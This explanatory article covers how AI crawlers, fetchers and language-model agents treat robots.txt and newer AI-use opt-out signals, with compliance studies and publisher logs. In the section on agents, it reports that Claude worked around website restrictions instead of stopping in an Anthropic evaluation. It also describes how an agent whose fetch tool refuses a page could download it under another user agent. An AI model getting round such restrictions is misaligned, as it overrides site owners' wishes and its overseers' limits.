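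The publisher cannot write a robots.txt line specifically for xAI, which makes the assistant Grok, because its fetcher sent the user agents of ordinary browsers. Chen, Canini and colleagues could recognise it only because they had put a different tag in the addresses they gave each service. The fetcher made a median of six requests per question, and its requests came from more than a thousand networks. Of 100 requests that the researchers checked by hand, only 38 came from hosting companies, so blocking data centres would miss most of them. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of similar behaviour, but xAI's fetcher did this on sites that allowed every bot.

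Google's fetchers ignore robots.txt but are easier to block at the server. Google publishes the network addresses they use, with a separate list for Google-Agent, so a site owner can use the agent's name and address together to block it without blocking Googlebot.

### When a language model chooses the next step

A crawler obeys robots.txt if its code is written to. With a language-model agent, a person sets a task and the model chooses each step, such as opening a page, clicking a button or running a command, after reading the result of the previous one. Whether the agent obeys robots.txt depends on which part of the system checks the file.

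An agent can comply in the same way as a crawler if the tool that fetches its pages checks robots.txt. The tool can refuse to fetch a disallowed page whether or not the model knows that the file exists. In the logs of Chen, Canini and colleagues, 99.9% of Claude-User's page requests came within an hour of a request for robots.txt.

Many agents instead control an ordinary browser, which never looks at the file. For such an agent to comply, the model has to get through several steps:

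1. It thinks of opening /robots.txt before using the site.
2. It works out which group of rules applies, although the browser may identify itself only as Chrome.
3. It concludes that the rules cover an agent acting for a person, a question on which the companies themselves disagree.
4. It stops, or consults the person, with the task unfinished.

A model may take every step needed to follow an opt-out on one visit and skip a step on the next, depending on how the person worded the task or what else is on the page. A programmer can fix a mistake in a parser for all future visits, but changing how a model behaves takes new instructions or more training, and the result is harder to check.

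Even a reliable check in one tool may not be enough if the agent has other tools. An agent whose fetching tool refuses a page may still be able to run a command that downloads it under another user agent. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, describes actions that Claude took on real websites. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A robots.txt rule doesn't block access, so it is unlikely to reliably stop a model that sometimes works around restrictions that do.

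Unlike older bots, models can understand notices in plain language. A site owner could write "AI agents, please don't submit this form" beside the form. A crawler's parser would ignore the sentence, but a model would read it along with the rest of the page and could comply. The owner would still depend on the model's developers having trained it to respect such requests.

Outsiders know little about what developers have done. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents from public information and correspondence with the developers, without testing the agents. How agents behave on the web and identify themselves was one of the two areas in which information was most often missing. Most of the agents don't disclose by default that they are AI. A site owner can't address a rule to an agent that has no name, and its visits may look like a person's.

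Staufer and colleagues report that nearly all the agents depend on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google trained their models to look for exclusion rules, most of these agents could start checking for them, even those built by other companies. Pywikibot similarly brought the nobots check to bots whose programmers had never heard of the tag. But a company that builds an agent can also add its own instructions, and may tell the model to finish the task even if a rule excludes it.

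The comparison with a browser works best for an agent that uses a person's own account. Chowdhury separates agents that fetch pages for a service, such as an answer engine, from agents that work for one particular person. Chowdhury argues that the second kind should have the access that person is entitled to, so a newspaper subscriber's agent could read the articles the subscriber has paid for. Under Chowdhury's protocol, the agent would present a signed token limited to certain pages. The newspaper would then know that the agent belonged to a subscriber, but not which one. ChatGPT's agent already identifies itself in part by signing its requests with Web Bot Auth, according to Corral and colleagues.

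### Where Wikipedia draws the line

Wikipedians have also had to decide what counts as a bot, because people edit with software that does anything from suggesting one correction to saving thousands. Under Wikipedia's bot policy as of May 2024, a program is a bot if it needs no further human decisions once launched. If a tool proposes changes and a person decides on each one, Wikipedians call this assisted editing, which usually doesn't require bot approval.

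Whether a tool counts as a bot depends on how much its user really decides. The faster someone works, the more edits they make and the less they intervene, the more likely others are to treat the tool as a bot. Bots normally make no more than twenty edits a minute without explicit approval. Someone who clicks "save" on thirty suggestions a minute nominally decides on each one, but can't be giving them much thought. The Bot Approvals Group settles doubtful cases.

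Fast editing is not an offence in itself, but when it causes damage, the policy treats bots, people using scripts and people working alone the same way. If an account makes hundreds of edits that go against consensus or contain mistakes an attentive person would have caught, the editing has to stop, or an administrator may block the account.

The policy also covers bots that edit when another user tells them to, which are Wikipedia's closest equivalent to user-triggered fetchers. Such a bot should preferably edit through the account of the person who asked. If it uses its own account, the operator has to verify the requester's identity and disclose their username, typically in the edit summary, so that other editors can see who requested the edit and complain to that person. A website that receives a request from ChatGPT-User has to rely on OpenAI's claim that somebody asked for the page,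 and cannot find out who.

The same definitions can apply to language-model agents. Suppose someone tells an agent to repair broken links in fifty articles. If the agent saves the changes without showing them to anyone, it is a bot, it needs approval, and a nobots tag on any of the articles applies to it. If the person reviews each change and decides whether to save it, the work is assisted editing.

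Wikipedians who disagree about whether the bot rules apply to a tool can ask the Bot Approvals Group. Site owners have no comparable body to ask about robots.txt, so each operator decides which of its own programs the file applies to. OpenAI didn't need anyone's agreement to exempt ChatGPT-User, and many of the site owners who had named it in their files probably never noticed.

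## Rules about how content is used after it is fetched

Disallow lines cover only fetching, so an operator can obey every one on a site and still do something the site's owner objects to. A newspaper may want Googlebot to collect its articles for search, but not want Google to train its Gemini language models on them. The second wish is a use preference, meaning that the owner accepts the fetch but asks the operator not to use the copy in certain ways, whereas an access rule is a request not to fetch the page at all.

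A site owner can usually see when a crawler breaks an access rule, because if GPTBot fetches a disallowed page, the request appears in the server's log. But if Google trained Gemini on an article that Googlebot had fetched for search, the log would show an ordinary visit from Googlebot. Chowdhury points out that HTTP cannot govern how content is used after it leaves the origin server.

A model's output is sometimes evidence of what it was trained on. If a chatbot recites an article word for word, its developer may well have trained on a copy, but that copy could have come from another site or been collected before the owner objected. The developer may also have trained on articles that the chatbot can't recite.

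Compliance with preferences about AI answers is easier to check. A site owner can hide an unguessable code in a page and then ask an AI assistant for it, as Chen, Canini and colleagues did on their test sites.

### Names that no crawler uses

Google announced one of the first use preferences, Google-Extended, in September 2023. The owner writes it as if it were a crawler's name:

```
User-agent: Google-Extended
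Disallow: /
```

Google says in its documentation that its existing crawlers do the fetching and that the name Google-Extended is "used in a control capacity". No program visits sites under that name, so an owner will never find it in a log, and a firewall rule against it has no effect.

According to PPC Land, the rule covers training future Gemini models and "grounding" in the Gemini app and Vertex AI, Google's service for developers. Grounding means giving a model pages to base its answer on. The rule doesn't affect a site's place in Google Search, but PPC Land reports that it doesn't cover Search's AI features either, so Google may still summarise a newspaper's reporting above the link to its article even if the newspaper disallows Google-Extended. Google began testing a separate switch for those features in June 2026, after the British regulator's order.

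Apple added the robots.txt name Applebot-Extended in June 2024. Apple says that it "does not crawl webpages" and only determines how the company uses pages that Applebot has collected. Site owners who disallow it refuse to let Apple use their pages for AI training. To keep a page out of Siri's AI-generated answers as well, the owner has to add a `nosnippet` tag, which reduces the page's entry in Apple's search suggestions to just its title.

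### Tags, files and extra lines

DeviantArt, a site where artists share their work, introduced the noai and noimageai tags in 2022. They go in a page's HTML:

```
<meta name="robots" content="noai, noimageai">
```

IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a monitoring page from the news industry's technical standards body, calls the noai and noimageai tags informal and unstandardised. Few sites have adopted them. In October 2024, Liu and colleagues found noai on 17 of the 10,000 most popular domains and noimageai on 16. In their separate survey of popular sites' robots.txt files, over 10% explicitly disallowed AI crawlers. The tag counts are two years old, but site owners have had little reason to adopt the tags since, because the large AI companies have instead promoted opt-outs that list their own user-agent names in robots.txt.

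The company Spawning designed ai.txt, a separate file of permissions for AI training. Software is supposed to read it when downloading an image or other media for training. This timing matters because an image dataset may be only a list of web addresses. If someone compiles the list in January and a developer downloads the images in June, the developer would see the owner's preference as of June.

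Cloudflare's Content-Signal line puts the preference inside robots.txt:

```
User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

Search Engine Roundtable's *Cloudflare Tries To Give Sites A Way To Block Google AI Overviews* reports that Cloudflare told Google about the line beforehand, but that Google hadn't said it would comply. The IETF's *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025) proposes the idea as an internet standard. Cloudflare has since added a `use=` setting with three levels (immediate, reference and full). According to Chowdhury, Cloudflare can withdraw a bot's "verified" status if the operator abuses these signals. That is a real penalty, but Cloudflare has to notice the abuse first.

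Really Simple Licensing, launched in September 2025, lets site owners set terms for the use of their content as well as allow or refuse it. The owner adds a line to robots.txt with the address of a licence, which can require payment for AI training, for example. A nonprofit, the RSL Collective, manages the format, and Yahoo and the publishing platform Medium were among the first participants.

### An earlier attempt by publishers

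Publishers had already tried to put licence terms in machine-readable form. In October 2006, groups representing newspapers and book publishers announced the Automated Content Access Protocol (ACAP). They argued that robots.txt was too crude for their business because it could only include or exclude content, and they wanted search engines to follow more detailed permissions. They finished the first version in November 2007.

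The large search engines never adopted ACAP. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, said in March 2008, "At present it does not fit with the way our systems operate". Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's MSN reaffirmed their support for robots.txt. Exalead, a small French search engine, was the only one to confirm it would use ACAP. In 2011 the publishers handed the project to the IPTC.

ACAP failed even though its backers included some of the largest news producers. Publishers could set whatever terms they liked, but search engines could ignore those terms without losing anything, and publishers that withdrew from search lost readers.

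### The IETF's drafts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) set up a working group called AI Preferences in January 2025, according to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). One of the group's two main drafts defines a vocabulary of uses, and the other explains how to attach a preference to a page.

Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define three uses:

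| Label | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `train-ai` | Changing the learned parameters of a generative AI model | Training a new version of Gemini |
| `ai-use` | Giving content to a generative model as input, unless the user supplied it directly | A chatbot answering from a page it found |
| `search` | Choosing pages and directing people to them, with a link and any excerpts | An ordinary list of search results |

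Search takes priority over `train-ai` and `ai-use`. If an owner allows search and refuses `train-ai`, a search engine may still train a model on the page to rank results, as long as it uses the model only for search. AI summaries don't count as search. The owner in this example has stated no preference about `ai-use`, so its value is "unknown", and under the draft each operator decides how to handle that.

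Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, offer two ways to state a preference. The server can send a Content-Usage header with each page, or the owner can add Content-Usage lines to robots.txt:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Content-Usage: /press/ train-ai=y
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

The crawler first uses the Allow and Disallow lines to decide whether to fetch a page. The operator then applies the Content-Usage line with the longest matching path. In this example, the operator may train on pages under /press/ but not on the rest. If two Content-Usage lines for the same path conflict, the refusal takes precedence, whereas an Allow line takes precedence over a Disallow line with a path of equal length.

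Pages under /drafts/ have no use preference, because the draft attaches preferences only to pages that crawlers may fetch. Preferences aren't retroactive. If the owner adds `train-ai=n` today, it applies to a page only after the crawler downloads the new robots.txt file and then fetches the page again.

By late 2026 neither draft was a standard. IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* shows that the group had moved its deadline for submitting them for approval from August 2025 to August 2026. IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), an AI-generated account of a March meeting, describes an earlier final review that ended without consensus. Members could not agree on AI output or on what to exempt as search, and removed the disputed terms. The September version of the vocabulary again has a category for AI use, but includes a notice that its contents don't reflect consensus "either in whole or part". Lumar,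 which sells website-auditing software, lists no deployments of Content-Usage beyond the authors' own demonstrations.

### The shared training token

On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a narrower proposal to the same working group. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced on the same day that they would support it. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, gives Kelley's example:

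```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This group opts the whole site out of AI training, except for the press kit. Like Google-Extended, the name doesn't belong to any crawler. Kelley added a name instead of a new kind of line, which has a practical advantage because Google's parser drops lines it doesn't recognise (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*).

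The `User-agent: *` group never covers this token, so a site owner who has disallowed every crawler, or GPTBot by name, still has to add the new group to state a shared preference.

None of the companies honoured the token when they announced it. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027, and Google plans to follow early in the year. OpenAI said "in the coming months", and Kelley wrote that Anthropic had begun the work. The companies also won't all apply the token in the same way, since Google will apply it to grounding in Gemini as well as training. Microsoft will stop treating its older signals, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI opt-outs on 1 March 2027, so sites that rely on them will lose their opt-out unless they switch to the new token.

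### One file and three operators

Suppose a newspaper wants to appear in search but refuses training. It could post this file:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: Google-Extended
User-agent: Applebot-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

Googlebot may fetch the articles because the star group covers it. To honour the refusal, Google would have to check each article's address against the Google-Extended group and keep the result with the saved copy. The search index could use that copy, but the engineers who assemble training data for Gemini would have to leave it out, along with any duplicates in other internal datasets. The Gemini app couldn't use it for grounding either.

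Apple would have to make a similar separation. Applebot collects the article, which Spotlight, Siri and Safari may list, but the teams that train Apple's foundation models have to filter it out. Apple says in its training data disclosure that it respects such directions. Siri could still use the article as context for an AI answer, because the file contains no `nosnippet`.

OpenAI has a separate crawler for training, GPTBot, so the newspaper can confirm in its log that GPTBot stays away. But OpenAI could get the same articles in other ways. OAI-SearchBot may fetch them for search. Common Crawl's CCBot may also fetch them under the star group, and AI developers train on Common Crawl's archive. ChatGPT-User may fetch an article for a user's conversation, and Liu and colleagues warn that pages can enter training data this way if a company trains on its chat logs.

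The GPTBot line is only a request that GPTBot not crawl the newspaper's site, while the shared token is a preference about training itself. To honour that preference fully, OpenAI would have to find the newspaper's articles in its search data, third-party datasets and chat logs, and exclude them from training.

The newspaper's log would show visits from Googlebot, Applebot and OAI-SearchBot, and none from GPTBot, whether or not the three companies carried out these internal steps.

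### Whether the signals are worth having

The best argument for a shared vocabulary is that it spares owners from tracking crawler names. Publishers also have to watch for policy changes at companies they already know, as RFC 9969 points out. One line about training would also cover a company that starts crawling next year, if it supports the line.

A use preference can also be more precise than a ban on crawling. Chowdhury cites Longpre's team, which warns that publishers who exclude commercial training crawlers often exclude archives and researchers too. An archive can comply with `train-ai=n` and still preserve the page. Use preferences also help with mixed-use crawlers such as Googlebot, because a publisher can refuse one use and allow others.

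The owner also gets a dated record of the refusal. An operator that reads robots.txt can't easily claim it didn't know the owner had refused, and in some countries a machine-readable refusal may have legal weight.

Chowdhury objects that files such as ai.txt are "declarations with nothing behind them", and that robots.txt is "being asked to do the work of a licensing system". Keller and Thomson acknowledge that their IETF specification does not ensure that anyone follows a preference, and state that "Preferences are not a security mechanism."

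This is a fair description, but robots.txt had no means of enforcement in 1994 either, and the early search engines complied. More seriously, people could catch a crawler that ignored robots.txt and complain to its author, but nobody outside a company can catch it breaking a rule about training. Chowdhury acknowledges that signed statements of purpose don't solve this problem, and that what a company does with a page after delivery remains a matter of contract.

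The shared token has better prospects than ACAP because the companies that would have to obey it support it, and one of their engineers wrote it. But these companies agreed to less than publishers want. Publishers lose visitors when an assistant answers from their articles, and the token covers only training, except that Google also plans to apply it to grounding in Gemini.

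## How often bots comply, and why

A newspaper can check whether a crawler fetched a page that its robots.txt disallowed, though it can't check from outside whether Google left its articles out of Gemini's training data. Since 2024 several groups of researchers have tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt, some with the logs of ordinary websites and some with sites they built as bait. Most of the big companies' crawlers obeyed it, but ByteDance's crawler and nearly all the little-known programs that fetch pages for AI apps disobeyed it.

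Strictly speaking, a bot complies with a rule only if it read the rule and changed its behaviour because of it. Many bots obey rules by chance. A monitoring service that loads only a site's home page, once an hour, obeys `Disallow: /drafts/` and any reasonable crawl delay, even if its programmers never considered either rule. The site's owner is no worse off, but can't rely on this, because the service would keep loading the home page even if the owner disallowed it.

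To show that a bot complied in the strict sense, a researcher needs a log of the bot requesting robots.txt and some evidence that it would otherwise have behaved differently. The best evidence is a record of what the same bot did on the same site under a different robots.txt.

### Four files on one university site

Kim and colleagues (2025) studied the server logs of 36 websites at a university and found 130 bots that declared themselves by name. As an experiment, they posted four successively stricter robots.txt files on one of the sites. The first was a baseline. The second set a 30-second wait between requests, the third allowed access to only one part of the site, and the fourth disallowed everything.

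They then worked out a compliance ratio for each bot, with a different formula for each rule:

```
Crawl delay      = gaps of at least 30 seconds / all gaps
Single endpoint  = requests for the open part  / all requests
Disallow all     = requests for robots.txt     / all requests
```

Suppose a bot makes six requests, with gaps of 10, 35, 40, 12 and 60 seconds between them. Three of the five gaps are long enough, so its ratio under the 30-second delay is 3/5, or 0.6. (The gaps average 31.4 seconds, so over the whole visit this bot loads the server no more heavily than the owner asked. It still fails two-fifths of the test.)

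The last formula works because a crawler is always allowed to fetch robots.txt. On a site that disallows everything, a compliant crawler requests only that file.

| Rule | Average compliance ratio |
|---|---|
| Crawl delay of 30 seconds | 0.618 |
| Single endpoint | 0.314 |
| Disallow all | 0.261 |

On average, bots comply less as the rules get stricter, but individual bots differ widely. When robots.txt disallowed everything, ClaudeBot, GPTBot and Amazonbot all scored 1.000, meaning that they requested only that file. Bytespider scored 0.028, or about 35 forbidden requests for each request for the file. Headless browsers, which are ordinary browsers that a program runs without a window, scored 0.011, or about 90 forbidden requests for each permitted one. None of these bots scored close to the average of 0.261, which is the kind of figure that a minority that obeys completely and a majority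 that hardly obeys at all would produce.

### Reading the ratios

The crawl-delay average is probably high because many of the bots visit slowly anyway. Crawl-delay isn't part of the standard and Google has never supported it, yet the bots scored about twice as well on it as on the two rules that a conforming crawler must obey. It would be odd for operators to honour the optional line and neglect the compulsory ones. Some bots in the study also scored well without ever requesting robots.txt, which is hard to explain unless they were already slow or their operators fetched the file with another program and passed on a copy.

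Chance can also raise a score under the single-endpoint file. A bot that never reads the file still scores 0.3 if 30% of its requests would have gone to the open part of the site anyway. It is therefore more useful to compare each bot with its own behaviour under the baseline file. If a bot's share of long gaps rises from 0.60 to 0.62 when the delay is introduced, that is no evidence that it read the rule, but a bot whose share rises from 0.10 to 0.95 almost certainly did.

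The disallow-all formula has a different weakness, because the result depends on how often a bot fetches robots.txt. Imagine two bots that each take nine forbidden pages:

| Bot | Requests for robots.txt | Forbidden pages taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the file once | 1 | 9 | 0.10 |
| Reads the file before every page | 9 | 9 | 0.50 |

The second bot misbehaved exactly as much as the first but scores five times as high. A well-behaved crawler that reads robots.txt, leaves and doesn't return for months adds only one request to the log. If it never visits during the test, it has no ratio and isn't included in the average.

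Kim and colleagues exempted some search engines from the strict files, so comparisons between search engines and other kinds of bot should leave the exempted ones out. An exempted crawler may fetch any page, but the formula would count each page it fetches as a violation. Suppose three search crawlers comply fully and score 1.00, while a fourth, which is exempt, makes 5 requests for robots.txt and 95 for pages. The fourth scores 0.05 and lowers the group's average to about 0.76, even though all four followed the rules.

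These problems also make the decline from 0.618 to 0.261 hard to interpret, since the three formulas measure different things. The perfect scores are much more reliable evidence. A bot scores 1.000 under the last file only if it requested robots.txt and took no pages. But a bot that made one request scores the same as one that made a thousand, so a perfect score means more for crawlers that had visited often under the earlier files.

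### Who was behind the names

Kim and colleagues sorted requests by user agent, but any program can call itself ClaudeBot. A scraper that used the name to fetch disallowed pages would lower ClaudeBot's compliance ratio. To estimate how common this spoofing was, they checked which networks each bot's requests came from. If nearly all the requests under one name came from a single network, they treated the few from other networks as possibly spoofed. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues summarise the result as moderate compliance by AI bots, with some of the violations caused by spoofing.

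The method can find only a little spoofing. It compares requests against a bot's dominant network, so the suspect requests are by definition a small share of the bot's traffic. If impostors outnumbered the real crawler, their network would look like the genuine one. If they were spread over many networks and the crawler also used several, no network would dominate and the test couldn't be applied. The method can also wrongly flag genuine requests, since an operator may move a few machines to another hosting company. The estimate is better read as a sign that spoofing happens than as a measure of how much. Undetected spoofing doesn't weaken the perfect scores, because an impostor taking pages could only have lowered them.

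The 130 bots all gave their names, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. New York University's Engelberg Center surveyed online cultural collections and found that some bots identify themselves while others disguise where they come from. Bots tend to arrive in short swarms, and many institutions noticed them only when a collection went offline. The Center concludes that robots.txt isn't currently an effective way to prevent this. An operator who disguises a bot is unlikely to have programmed it to obey robots.txt, so a sample of self-declared bots probably makes compliance look more common than it is.

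### Sites built as bait

Liu and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by building two small websites. They disallowed all crawlers with a star group on one site and named each AI crawler separately on the other. They linked to both sites from pages they controlled and waited six months, from September 2024 to March 2025. When a crawler arrived, they compared its address with the operator's published list or, if there was no list, checked whether other people had seen the same crawler at neighbouring addresses.

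Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven complied with robots.txt: Amazonbot, Applebot, CCBot, ClaudeBot, GPTBot, Meta-ExternalAgent and OAI-SearchBot. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier count from this work, in which six of seven had complied. Bytespider fetched the file but took pages anyway. The ninth, ChatGPT-User, visited once without fetching robots.txt. The visit puzzled the researchers because ChatGPT-User is supposed to visit only when somebody asks ChatGPT something, and they hadn't asked it anything.

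Neither site was open to AI crawlers, so it is unknown what the seven would have done without a rule. But if a crawler follows a link to a new site, reads robots.txt and leaves, the file is very probably the reason. The sample is the greater limitation, because 12 of the 21 real crawlers on the researchers' list never came, including PerplexityBot and the crawlers of several smaller companies.

The two experiments agree wherever they tested the same crawler by the same kind of rule:

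| Crawler | Ratio on the university site, disallow all | Behaviour on the bait sites |
|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | 1.000 | Complied |
| ClaudeBot | 1.000 | Complied |
| GPTBot | 1.000 | Complied |
| Bytespider | 0.028 | Read the file and took pages |

Liu and colleagues also tested programs that fetch pages for AI assistants. They tried the 5,000 most popular apps in ChatGPT's store, grouped the resulting requests by network address and domain, and identified 23 outside crawlers. Of these, 20 never fetched robots.txt, one had a bug, one skipped the file most of the time, and only one read and obeyed it.

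OpenAI's and Meta's own assistants both read robots.txt and didn't fetch the pages it disallowed. A person who asked ChatGPT for a disallowed page in November 2024 would therefore have got nothing. But they could have opened an app in the same store and got the page through a company the site's owner had probably never heard of, because a rule naming ChatGPT-User didn't apply to those companies.

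Meta's assistant obeyed robots.txt, but its requests came from FacebookExternalHit and Meta-ExternalAgent rather than Meta-ExternalFetcher, the name given in Meta's documentation. Meta also used the first two names when collecting training data. If a site owner had disallowed only Meta-ExternalFetcher, no program in the test would have looked for that line.

### Where the results conflict

The two papers differ on whether Perplexity promises to obey robots.txt, probably because the company has separate policies for two programs. Liu and colleagues record a promise for PerplexityBot, which builds Perplexity's search index. *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, by Cui, Zha and colleagues, reports that the company makes this promise for PerplexityBot but not for Perplexity-User.

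Cui and colleagues asked AI services for current prices on a shop's site that disallowed their bots. Perplexity answered correctly 56% of the time and ChatGPT 60%, while Cohere and You.com never did. Cui and colleagues take the correct answers as signs that PerplexityBot and ChatGPT-User had broken the rule. That is plausible, but prices also appear on comparison sites and in search results, and the researchers had no access to the shop's logs. Cloudflare's test with unknown domains, which Perplexity disputed, is better evidence because the pages existed nowhere else.

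The record for ChatGPT-User is more confusing, since researchers who did have server logs got different results:

| Date | What the site disallowed | What ChatGPT-User did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The whole site | Read the file and stopped | Liu and colleagues |
| September 2024 to March 2025 | The whole site | Visited once, unprompted, without reading the file | Liu and colleagues |
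| 28 March 2025 | One folder | Read the file and fetched a page in the folder | Cui and colleagues |
| August 2025 | The whole site | Read the file and stopped | Corral and colleagues |

In the two log lines that Cui and colleagues printed, ChatGPT-User requested robots.txt at 21:25:57 and the disallowed page within the same second, from the same address. Their site was open except for one folder, whereas in both tests where the fetcher stopped, the whole site was off limits to it. The program may have checked only for a complete ban, or OpenAI may have changed the code between tests. Each result rests on very few visits, so a temporary fault could also explain it. On all of these dates, OpenAI was still telling site owners that they could opt out through robots.txt.

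### Refused pages inside the models

Cui and colleagues also looked for disallowed text in the models themselves. They took sentences from news and magazine sites that disallowed all the crawlers, gave a model one sentence and asked for the next. Each of four commercial models returned between 33 and 112 of the 1,796 sentences nearly word for word, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro returned the most. One answer from Claude 3 Haiku reproduced a stray piece of HTML code from a newspaper's page.

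This is much weaker evidence of broken rules than it looks. The prompt to the commercial models listed words from the correct answer and told the model to use them, so a capable model could sometimes have reconstructed the sentence without having seen it. The stray HTML is harder to explain that way. But the sentences all dated from before 10 May 2023, three months before OpenAI published GPTBot's name, and a company that collected them then could not have broken a rule that site owners wrote later. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the companies could also have got the text through a licence or a third party's dataset.

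### Counts from publishers' logs

There is no controlled experiment for 2026 on the scale of these two. Most of the newer numbers come from TollBit, which sells publishers a way to charge AI bots. TollBit counts every request to a disallowed address as a bypass, whatever the operator says about its bot.

| Period | What TollBit counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | AI bots' requests that bypassed robots.txt | 3.3% | TollBit |
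| Second quarter of 2025 | The same | 13.26% | TollBit |
| Last quarter of 2025 | AI bots' scrapes that bypassed robots.txt | 30% (42% for ChatGPT-User) | Digiday |
| First half of 2026, Europe | Identified AI page fetchers that reached disallowed addresses | About 15% | Search Engine Journal |

TollBit (2025) published the first two figures itself, and Digiday reported the third. The last row covers only European sites and only the programs that fetch pages for assistants, so the lower figure for 2026 doesn't show a fall.

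Some of the rise before that came from publishers adding rules throughout the period, not from bots changing their behaviour. A bot that never reads robots.txt and spreads its visits evenly over 100 sites bypasses a rule on 3% of visits when three of the sites have one, and on 30% when thirty do. Publishers probably weren't adding rules fast enough to explain a ninefold increase in a year, though. Assistants' fetchers, which obey less often, were also making up more of the traffic.

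The 42% for ChatGPT-User covers the last quarter of 2025. On 9 December, OpenAI withdrew its promise that this fetcher would obey disallow lines. Unless nearly all the bypasses happened in the three weeks that remained, the fetcher was ignoring disallow lines while OpenAI's documentation still offered them as an opt-out. Cui and colleagues' log from March is further evidence of this.

Search Engine Journal reports that in the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User fetched disallowed pages from close to half of the European sites that named it in robots.txt. The shares for Bytespider and YouBot were similar, but of the three, ChatGPT-User did this on the most sites. PPC Land (2026) points out that a fetcher nobody has named can't break a rule against it, so a low count "may only establish obscurity". This caveat applies to Claude-User, which few European sites disallowed.

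TollBit also found that bots ignored the rules of the median European site nearly three times as often as those of the median North American one. The sample was 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. TollBit's cofounder guesses that the gap exists because AI companies want text in more languages. But neither Cloudflare nor the security company DataDome sees a similar gap in bot traffic between the two regions. TollBit's European and North American customers may also be different kinds of publishers, which could produce the gap, so a second source should confirm it before anyone tries to explain it.

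### Traffic in return for crawling

Search engines had an obvious reason to obey robots.txt. They needed sites to stay open to them, and they could offer visitors in exchange. If this were the main reason that AI companies comply, the ones that send the most visitors per page crawled should be the most careful. Cloudflare's figures for pages crawled per visitor sent make it possible to check:

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Perplexity | Google | Source |
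|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 286,000 | | | | Cloudflare |
| July 2025 | 38,000 | About 1,100 | 194 | | Chowdhury |
| May 2026 | 11,122 | 857 | | 5 | TechnologyChecker |
| July 2026 | Under 2,000 | High hundreds | About 190 | About 5 | Chowdhury |
| October 2026 | 484 | Above 484 | 4,049 | | SEOmator |

The 2025 figures come originally from Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap*. TechnologyChecker (2026) and SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) are company reports of the same data.

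The ratios change too sharply to reflect only how generous each company is. Anthropic's fell in the summer of 2026 as the company divided its traffic among several named bots. OpenAI's is now hard to interpret because sites can no longer tell from ChatGPT's links where a visitor came from. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it couldn't confirm Cloudflare's figures and that its new search feature was sending a fast-growing number of visitors, according to Dataconomy (2025).

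Even with a generous allowance for error, the 2025 ranking contradicted the traffic theory. Anthropic gave sites the least traffic in return, yet its crawler obeyed perfectly in both experiments. Perplexity gave more than either Anthropic or OpenAI, but Cloudflare accused it of disguising its crawler. Traffic may explain why search engines comply, but AI companies must have other reasons.

Site owners have little traffic to lose by refusing AI companies, at least directly. In May 2026, AI chatbots together sent 0.29% of the search referrals that Cloudflare observed, by TechnologyChecker's count. But PPC Land cites a study from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that disallowed AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. That is far more traffic than chatbots were sending, so either refusing crawlers reduces traffic in some other way, or the publishers that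 refused were already losing readers for other reasons.

### Reputation, blocks and deals

Being recognisable seems to matter more. The crawlers that obeyed in both experiments belong to large companies that publish their bots' names, and journalists and researchers test those bots repeatedly. Nobody was watching the companies behind the 23 app crawlers, and a headless browser carries no company's name. An operator's public promise was also a fairly good guide to whether its crawler would obey. Among the crawlers that visited the bait sites uninvited, every one whose operator had promised to obey did so, except ChatGPT-User on its one stray visit. Liu and colleagues found no promise from ByteDance about Bytespider. ByteDance is also the clearest exception to the theory that recognisable operators comply, since it is large and famous and its crawler ignores robots.txt while using its own name.

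An operator caught breaking rules also risks losing access. Since December 2024 Cloudflare has let publishers automatically block crawlers that don't respect robots.txt. A bot that loses its trusted status with Cloudflare may be shut out of many sites at once, which the company calls "a deterrent with teeth" (quoted in PPC Land). Refusals are already common. Elbeyoglu (2026) reports in *Monthly AI Crawler Report* that 23.1% of AI bots' requests in November met an error in the 400s, although those errors include requests for pages that don't exist.

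The threat of blocking encourages compliance among operators who intend to keep using their own names. It can backfire with others, because blocking mainly affects bots that identify themselves truthfully, and an operator who expects to be blocked may disguise its bot as Chrome.

Operators can also gain access to pages that block their bots by licensing the content. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 of the popular sites that Liu and colleagues followed removed their rules against GPTBot. Many belonged to publishers that had announced deals with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast and Stack Exchange. More than ten sites owned by the British publisher Future removed the rule in May 2024 and changed nothing else in their files, though its chief executive said three months later that there was no partnership. The rule had become something publishers could bargain with, but it is worth money only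 if the crawler obeys it. A company that is asking publishers for licences has good reason not to be caught taking the same articles without paying.

Bot operators also gave up little by complying when researchers ran most of these tests. Of the 582,281 robots.txt files that Cui and colleagues collected in April 2024, just 2.3% named GPTBot, so OpenAI could obey all of them and still crawl nearly everything. Sometimes it could still get the pages it was barred from crawling through Common Crawl, whose archive AI developers use for training. Cui and colleagues found 5,880 conflicts in which a file disallowed an AI company's crawler but allowed Common Crawl's, or the reverse.

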